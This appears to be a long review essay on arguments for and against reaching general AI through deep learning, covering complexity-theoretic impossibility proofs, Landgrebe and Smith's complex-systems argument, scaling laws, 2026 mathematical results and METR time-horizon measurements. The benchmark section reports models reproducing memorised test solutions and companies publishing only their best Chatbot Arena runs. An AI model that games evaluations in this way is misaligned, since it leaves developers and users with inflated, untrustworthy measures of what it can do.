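The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts Hirahara's theorem but not the conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues drew from it. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that their symbol for the distribution of examples changes meaning partway through the argument. It stands for human behaviour in the story about Ingenia, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any such distribution. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might fail on those strings, and then the contradiction would not arise. The proof shows only that no tractable method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, and theorists had known something close to that since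 the 1980s.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey.

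NP-hardness describes the worst case. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logic puzzle unsolvable because the general class of such puzzles is NP-hard, when that puzzle might belong to an easy subclass. In practice, people get useful answers to many problems whose worst cases are too hard to solve. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have already delivered most of the benefits expected from a proof that P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

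Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, sentences mostly follow a grammar, and photographs contain edges and objects. Learning methods can exploit this structure through their inductive bias, the built-in preferences for some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet detect the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for random dots.

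The "no free lunch" theorems are another family of impossibility results. According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such results, they show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when every possible problem is equally likely. Almost all of those problems are noise that nobody would want to learn, so the theorems don't rule out learning human intelligence from data. A proof that machines can't learn from people would have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour, and the Ingenia theorem doesn't address that question.

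### Whether anyone can repair the proof

Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their distributions are not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample them efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement rules out far too few distributions. For example, it allows behaviour that consists of scrambled codes from a cryptographic function, which no method could learn to predict and nobody has found in ordinary human behaviour.

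Perhaps people sometimes behave in ways that are as hard to learn as that. With patience, someone can carry out almost any algorithm on paper, including an encryption. But their working might appear in the data, which would make the pattern much easier to learn. If an engineer removed the working and kept only the encrypted message, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict it. To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms, then show that an important part of it is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that this is impossible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

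Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that language models predict the next word of human text, which is a product of human behaviour, far better than guessing would. Tests that expose strange mistakes don't change this, because the standard requires success on average over the situations people meet, not in every one. Defenders of the theorem could reply that it concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity doesn't refute it. That is correct, but it also means the theorem doesn't show whether learning is feasible at the level of complexity people deal with.

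In a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest treated the result as settled, and the main text doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They wrote that the sun would die out before machine learning produced AGI. Much of the article concerns a different mistake, treating AI models as explanations of the mind. A news page from Radboud University, where both work, reports their comparison with tide tables, which predicted high water long before anyone knew what caused it. The comparison makes a good point about psychology but has little bearing on AGI, since a ship's captain can rely on a tide table even if it doesn't explain the tides.

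Guerzhoy (2026) argues from evolution in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks a materialist who had to choose should sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept the unlikely event. But nobody has shown that producing such creatures is intractable, so it is easier to drop that assumption.

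### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument of their book and answer its critics. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour equations can capture, from complex systems, which have interacting parts, exchange energy with their surroundings, and keep evolving new kinds of behaviour. They argue that people and the world they live in are complex systems, which mathematics can model only partially and for limited purposes. Because computers can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will ever reproduce what people do. Their argument doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or on any limit to computing speed.

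The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic for some quantity if its average over one long history equals its average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics to show how the two can differ. In each round, a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. These multipliers average 1.05, so the mean wealth of a very large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about as often as lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

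A player who starts with €100 has an expected wealth of about €13,150 after 100 rounds, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses ends up with 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money, and their gains are no guide to what a typical player can expect.

Machine learning also relies on averages. Training lowers a model's average loss on a set of examples, and statistical theory links this average to the expected loss on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. Engineers call a change in the distribution "distribution shift". Landgrebe and Smith argue that because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, the situations a system meets in use will always differ from those in its training data, so even excellent test results can't guarantee how it will perform in the future.

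### What distribution shift rules out

The gamble is a poor example of something that machines can't learn. From a few hundred rounds, a simple program could work out the two multipliers and their odds, then predict both the crowd's growing average and the typical player's ruin. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule behind it never changes. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't extend to real complex systems, which they think lack such regularity. Their argument must then rest on that lack of regularity, because non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent learning. But human life has plenty of regularity, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves allow that language models have captured most of syntax.

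A system can also be right in cases where nothing guarantees that it will be. The taxi-fare formula learned from short city rides misprices the flat-rate airport trip, but it would still be right for a 40-kilometre trip on the same tariff as the city rides, even though both trips lie outside the training data. The outcome depends on whether the learned rule still applies, and no theorem about distribution shift can settle that in general. Finding out requires examining what a particular system learned and testing it on new cases.

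In a passage on self-driving cars in their book, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that human drivers don't offer this either. He would instead compare how many serious accidents human drivers and self-driving cars cause.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. But evolution and years of experience have prepared the brain extensively. If one physical system can use its past to cope with a changing world, the changes can't be what stops another from doing so. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a reason why computers in particular can't do it, and they argue that the necessary models are unobtainable.

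### Whether intelligence requires a model of a brain

They develop this claim in three objections to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the strongest form of the physical Church–Turing thesis:

1. The principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved.
2. It says that a computer could simulate a brain once someone supplied the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them, and nobody has the equations or could take the measurements.
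3. Even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce a single history, and would not predict an open environment.

The first objection is right. The second is a strong argument against copying a particular person atom by atom, and defenders of emulation need to explain how much detail they could leave out. The third is too demanding. A living brain predicts an open environment only roughly and for short stretches, so a simulated one wouldn't have to do better.

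Rapaport's main objection is that the argument assumes engineers must emulate the brain. Landgrebe and Smith state in their book that emulating the "human neurocognitive system" is the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating it, which only means getting the same results. He says most AI researchers want the results. The results also wouldn't have to match any one person's exactly, since human abilities vary widely and a machine only has to fall within that range. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

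Partial models may even be an advantage. A balloonist who tried to track every molecule of gas could not fly. People also act on a drastically simplified picture of the world, and Rapaport suspects that they could not act without one.

Landgrebe and Smith might still insist that the machine must fully model the world it acts in, even if it needn't model a brain. The good regulator theorem from control theory seems to support them, but only for optimal control, as Brcic and Yampolskiy note. Under the theorem, the simplest of the best possible controllers of a system must behave like a model of that system. They add that a controller can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house comfortable without any model of the weather.

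Evolution produced brains that cope with a complex world, though nobody wrote down equations for the brains or the world. Variation and selection kept whatever worked, and training a network is similar. This undermines the claim that someone must model a complex system before producing one. Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that evolution built living tissue and that no algorithm does what the tissue does. But they would then need an argument about what computers can't do, beyond the difficulty of describing 10²⁶ particles.

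Landgrebe and Smith call the impossibility mathematical, and compare it with Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. He finds passages denying that any "existing" or "known" mathematics can do the job, which leaves open the possibility that someone will invent mathematics that can. Landgrebe and Smith answer that inventing it would take a greater revolution than the calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He adds that a textbook on complex systems cited by Landgrebe and Smith describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

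One of the book's more specific claims was that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Soon afterwards, in July 2023, Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably already responded appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

### What universal approximation theorems show

Some defenders of deep learning think a theorem supports their side. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. In a later, more general form of the theorem, such a network with enough neurons can match any function that is continuous on a closed and bounded set of inputs to within any margin of error, however small, everywhere on that set. The neurons' non-linear step can be almost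 any function that isn't a polynomial.

In a network with one input, a neuron that replaces negative totals with zero adds one bend to an otherwise straight graph. With enough bends, the graph becomes a chain of short straight pieces that can follow any smooth curve as closely as desired. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, a big enough network can match it.

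Landgrebe and Smith make three fair criticisms of this inference. First, the theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. Second, it covers a bounded set of inputs, whereas the world keeps producing new ones. For example, a network of this kind that matches a wave perfectly between 0 and 10 will continue in a straight line after its last bend. Third, the theorem assumes that the function to approximate is fixed. This criticism is weaker than it looks, because the inputs can include what has happened so far, and a fixed rule such as "check today's price before you order" works well when prices change.

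A sufficiently large lookup table can also approximate any such function, so the theorem is not evidence that networks will become intelligent. It does answer the objection that networks are too simple in form to represent what people do. Guerzhoy draws the same lesson in his 2026 paper, which sorts the best-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke. Surprisingly many concern what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they seem to be about what it can represent.

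### The criticism of benchmarks

If no theorem settles what networks can learn, test results matter more, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that the tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Bad tests lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it.

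On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, leading models scored about 23% when it came out, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the gap. They also report that some commercial models could guess a wrong answer option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before, and that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies, and published only the best result. These cases fit Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

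Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the audits don't prove their impossibility thesis, since a broken test can't show whether an ability is present or missing. They predict that tests built from constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. Computer-checked proofs of previously unproved theorems already count against this prediction, because no solution could have leaked into the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a logic system, which they have always accepted computers can handle, but they would then have to restrict the prediction to complex systems.

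## The case that deep learning is enough

No one has proved that deep learning will reach AGI or that it can't. Its supporters base their case on what it has already achieved, which now includes results on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Critics can accept those achievements and still doubt that deep learning will lead to general intelligence.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included the physicist Jared Kaplan found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, text and computation. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the results with one formula:

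L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that no model can remove, because most sentences could continue in several ways. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

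An older DeepMind model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. With roughly the same computation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Gopher was too big for the amount of text it learned from, and Chinchilla did beat it on most tests.

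In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the paper's graphs and found that the published constants didn't fit it. They estimated E at about 1.82, A at 482, B at 2,085, α at 0.35 and β at 0.37. The original constants implied that Chinchilla should have been much smaller and trained on far more text, whereas the corrected ones imply almost exactly the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built. Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower than Gopher's, at 1.97 compared with 2.00.

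Companies plan with such curves. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains that a team fits a curve to small training runs, then commits a year of computing time based on the extrapolation. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value. But each further gain takes much more computation than the last. By the corrected formula, 170 times Chinchilla's computation, or about 10²⁶ operations, would lower the loss only from 1.97 to 1.88, even with the best possible balance of weights and text.

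### What a lower loss leaves open

A drop of 0.09 in the loss could bring a great deal of new ability or very little, because the loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The model has more or less learned to multiply, but its average loss has fallen by only ln(9)/100,000, or about 0.00002, which is too small to notice on the loss curve.

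Abilities can also seem to arrive suddenly. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 70% of the time gets the whole calculation right only 3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Some researchers argue from cases like this that "emergent abilities" look sudden because of strict scoring, and that a measure with partial credit would show smooth progress. The AI researcher Jason Wei restates their argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* but doesn't think it debunks the phenomenon. Anyone who needs the correct answer still sees a sudden improvement, and smooth progress on a partial measure helps forecasters only if they knew beforehand which measure to watch.

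*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports the losses of the company's models on a fixed set of data from OpenAI's own code, so the numbers aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. He wrote that OpenAI started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects more abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes both men in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics, since everything else about the models was improving too.

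### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument for scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He found the same pattern across 70 years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built expert knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, but those systems were then overtaken by more general methods that could use more computation. Many chess programmers, for example, had tried to encode how good players understand the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Sutton advised researchers to work on methods that keep improving with more computation, and he named search and learning as the two that seem to do so without limit.

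This is a good reason to bet against hand-coded knowledge, but a much weaker reason to think that present methods are enough, because a method can beat all its rivals and still stall before human level. Researchers also had to invent the winning methods, such as Go programs that learn by playing against themselves and image networks that look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture. Sutton himself later turned against LLMs, which learn from what people wrote rather than from their own experience.

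### Rewards that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers took LLMs beyond imitating text. If a model solves a problem in 2 out of 100 attempts, training can make the choices in those two attempts more likely, until the model solves similar problems most of the time.

If all 100 attempts fail, the method has nothing to reinforce, so it depends on a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes. This fits Pachocki's view that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data.

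Progress sped up at about the time developers adopted this kind of training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. But further gains from longer reasoning take more and more computation. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition climbed steadily with computation, both in training and in use. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. If ten more points took ten times as much computation, thirty more points would take a thousand times as much.

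### Whether scaling alone explains the progress

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. It should have fallen if bigger pretraining runs had driven recent progress. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning.

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He stressed that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

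| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but only the third most capable model. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller mismatch. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pretraining has started to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the apparent acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Even if the acceleration is real, the loss figures don't show whether it came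 from more computation or better ways of using it.

Kaplan answers that algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish also attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Both are describing only their own company, but the OpenAI figures support the same conclusion.

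So "scaling alone" is a poor description of what happened. But the new ideas were ways of training and using deep networks, so they don't vindicate critics who said that deep learning itself would stop yielding progress. Computation also still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, where testing an idea means training models. The record since 2023 supports the claim that deep learning with suitable additions can make a great deal of progress. It also makes extrapolation riskier, because a scaling law predicts what the next large run will achieve with a known method, but no comparable law predicts when someone will think of the next good method.

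### The mathematical results of 2026

The gains from the new methods are easy to see in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard math problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Sarma and colleagues had found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and Tier 4 took fourteen months.

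AI has solved many open problems as well as benchmark problems, whose answers are already known. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, recounts the sequence. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Hundreds more solutions to open questions followed in October.

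The Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in November, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million, roughly 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already proved a weaker version in October, which carried most of the consequences for number theory. The weaker version allowed an error of about 30 billion for primes up to a trillion, while the full hypothesis reduces that limit to something closer to a million.

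*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that had worked in a simplified setting, and he found the situation in number theory that most resembled it. Claude took the lead from there. A classic argument for a related problem relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times an equation has the same solution, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, as long as the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected that line alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

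Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, call the result empty because a proof should give people insight they can share, and millions of lines of code don't. Aaronson also thinks mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. This complaint is reasonable as a point about the purpose of mathematics, but it is weaker as an argument against the machine's ability, since finding a correct proof that nobody understands yet is harder than finding one that people understand. Still, explaining results to colleagues is part of a mathematician's job, and a definition of AGI based on human work would include it.

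### What people inferred from the Riemann proof

In a post of 22 November, Marcus wrote that the proof had depended on extensive human guidance and that it was not AGI. Alpöge's account supports his point about guidance, since a specialist chose the problem, the approach and the setting. But guidance can't explain the whole result, because mathematicians had guided one another's attempts at a proof since 1859 without success, and Alpöge says the steps that amazed him came from Claude.

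Yudkowsky found the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis alarming because it ruled out a possibility that earlier results had left open, that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem, so nobody could say it was chosen afterwards to fit what AI could do. Forecasters had not expected a proof until about 2035. Yudkowsky inferred that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the work of making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, though the same production line might get there.

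Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks superintelligence is arriving, the Hindustan Times reports. He argues that proving the hypothesis was harder than the intellectual work in nearly every major human field, and he called the discovery of the atomic bomb a homework problem by comparison. He thinks a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds models back in other areas.

Wang's argument depends on a single scale of difficulty, so that a machine that can do the hardest task can also do all the easier ones. This is a fair rule of thumb for people, but it has failed for machines, which beat the world chess champion decades before they could hold a conversation. LLMs are far broader than a chess program, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but tasks still become easy for LLMs in a different order from the one in which people learn them. Wang also allows that models need knowledge of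 the field, context and know-how. If those are hard to acquire, lacking them could hold models back for a long time, however good the models are at mathematics.

Yudkowsky's narrower conclusion is better supported. Parts of AI research are easy to test because an idea has worked if it lowers a model's loss on a fixed set of data. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, described a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss means a better model, and better models produce more clever ideas. How far the loop runs depends on how much of the research can be tested this way and how much consists of deciding what is worth trying.

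### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different kinds on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks, which were mostly in software and took from seconds to around 30 hours. They then ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time.

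Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, half of those that take 2 hours, and 10% of those that take 16 hours. Its 50% horizon is 2 hours, but its 80% horizon on the same curve is only about half an hour, so a horizon means little without its success rate. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them much faster.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete 50% of the time: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Later that spring, METR put Claude Mythos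 Preview at 4 hours at the stricter 80% level. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after that, doubling in under four months.

Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 help show how reliable METR's time horizon trend is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take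 30, but does increase beyond that. The tenfold rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls mostly within that range, so it represents less progress than the later rise from 40 minutes to many hours.

### Work that is hard to check

METR needed tasks that it could score automatically, and those are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. But much professional work depends on other people and has goals that shift along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was any good. The weakest part of the case for deep learning is the assumption that success on checkable tasks will carry over to such work.

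There are reasons to expect some skills learned on checkable problems to carry over to other work. A model that has learned on mathematics to notice a mistake and go back can do the same with a business plan, and many loosely defined jobs have parts that can be checked. Developers can also have people or other models judge work that no program can score. But judges make errors, and training rewards whatever they rate highly. A decision such as which research direction to pursue may take years to prove right or wrong, which leaves very few rewards to learn from.

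METR has begun to test this with longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

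*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on the writer Ramez Naam's site, compares benchmark results with figures from inside the AI companies, which show agents doing worse on ordinary work. On real tasks, agents reached 80% success only for work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

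TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a success rate of 79%, but managed only 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. They remained weak at research judgement and planning experiments, and people often had to correct mistakes in work that looked finished.

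These numbers suggest that task length is not the main obstacle. If an agent is reliable only on tasks of up to fifteen minutes but finishes nearly half of those about ten times as long, it must be failing many short tasks for other reasons, perhaps because the request was vague or the agent didn't know how the team works. If so, longer time horizons on clean tasks won't be enough to make agents dependable at work.

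### Whether AGI already exists

In their *Nature* essay, Chen and colleagues say that AGI has already arrived, and that people resist the idea because they hold machines to a standard no human meets. Nobody is an expert in everything, and clever people make silly mistakes. Chen and colleagues take general intelligence to require enough breadth and depth across many fields, but not perfection or a humanlike way of thinking. They think LLMs should be judged as we judge other people, by what they say and do, and that this kind of evidence, including success in the Turing test, now supports the conclusion that LLMs have general intelligence.

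Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. The researchers also cite a comparison of how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when told that the matter was uncertain. They add that in medical studies, models stayed accurate when key information was removed, but became unstable after minor changes to the cases.

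The pigeon example shows that one narrow test can't establish general intelligence, but it doesn't rule out behaviour as evidence, because more varied tests would soon expose what a pigeon can't do. The news and medical studies are the stronger part of the reply, since they found behavioural failures that overall scores had hidden. The economic part is weaker. It relies on 2023 studies of automation and on the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. These are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and slow adoption can hold back productivity even when models are capable.

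A system can gain many new capabilities as it grows, but *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reserves the word "intelligence" for using such capabilities to solve problems with ever fewer resources and in ever less time. Test scores alone can't settle whether a model is intelligent in this sense, because they don't measure the resources and time each answer took.

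Much of the dispute is about how AGI is defined. If it means roughly the breadth of one educated person, with some bad lapses, Chen and colleagues have a good case, and the mathematical results of 2026 have strengthened it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel sets a much higher threshold, which requires a system to beat nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work. Agents are still well short of that, since they finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI.

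## Whether networks lack rules, composition and causal reasoning

Some critics think more training won't make agents dependable, because neural networks lack something that thinking requires. The oldest proposal is that they lack rules, meaning operations that apply to anything of the right kind, including things the learner has never met. Another is that they lack a grasp of cause and effect. Critics tested networks for rules long before LLMs existed, so we can check how their predictions turned out.

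### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and the mind has rules for combining them. A rule for building thoughts of the form "x loves y" doesn't depend on who x and y are, so anyone who has the rule can think both thoughts. Such rules would also explain compositionality, the ability to work out what a new sentence means from its words and their arrangement.

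Nothing about a neural network guarantees this. Depending on its training examples, it might handle one of the two sentences and fail on the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that engineers could build a network that carries out the rules of a symbol system, but they thought the rules would then explain the thinking and the network would only implement them. They were right that there is no guarantee, but a network might still learn to be systematic, and only experiments can show whether it does.

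### What Marcus and Lake thought was missing

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, made ten criticisms of the deep networks of the time. He thought they mainly lacked variables, which are placeholders, like the x in algebra, that can stand for anything. As an example, he defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads that definition can say whether they have a schmister, but deep learning, he argued, had no way to learn from a definition.

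In his clearest example, an experiment from 1997, he trained small networks to reproduce binary numbers, using only even numbers. They correctly reproduced some even numbers that weren't in the training data, but failed on every odd number. For example, they turned 15 into 14.

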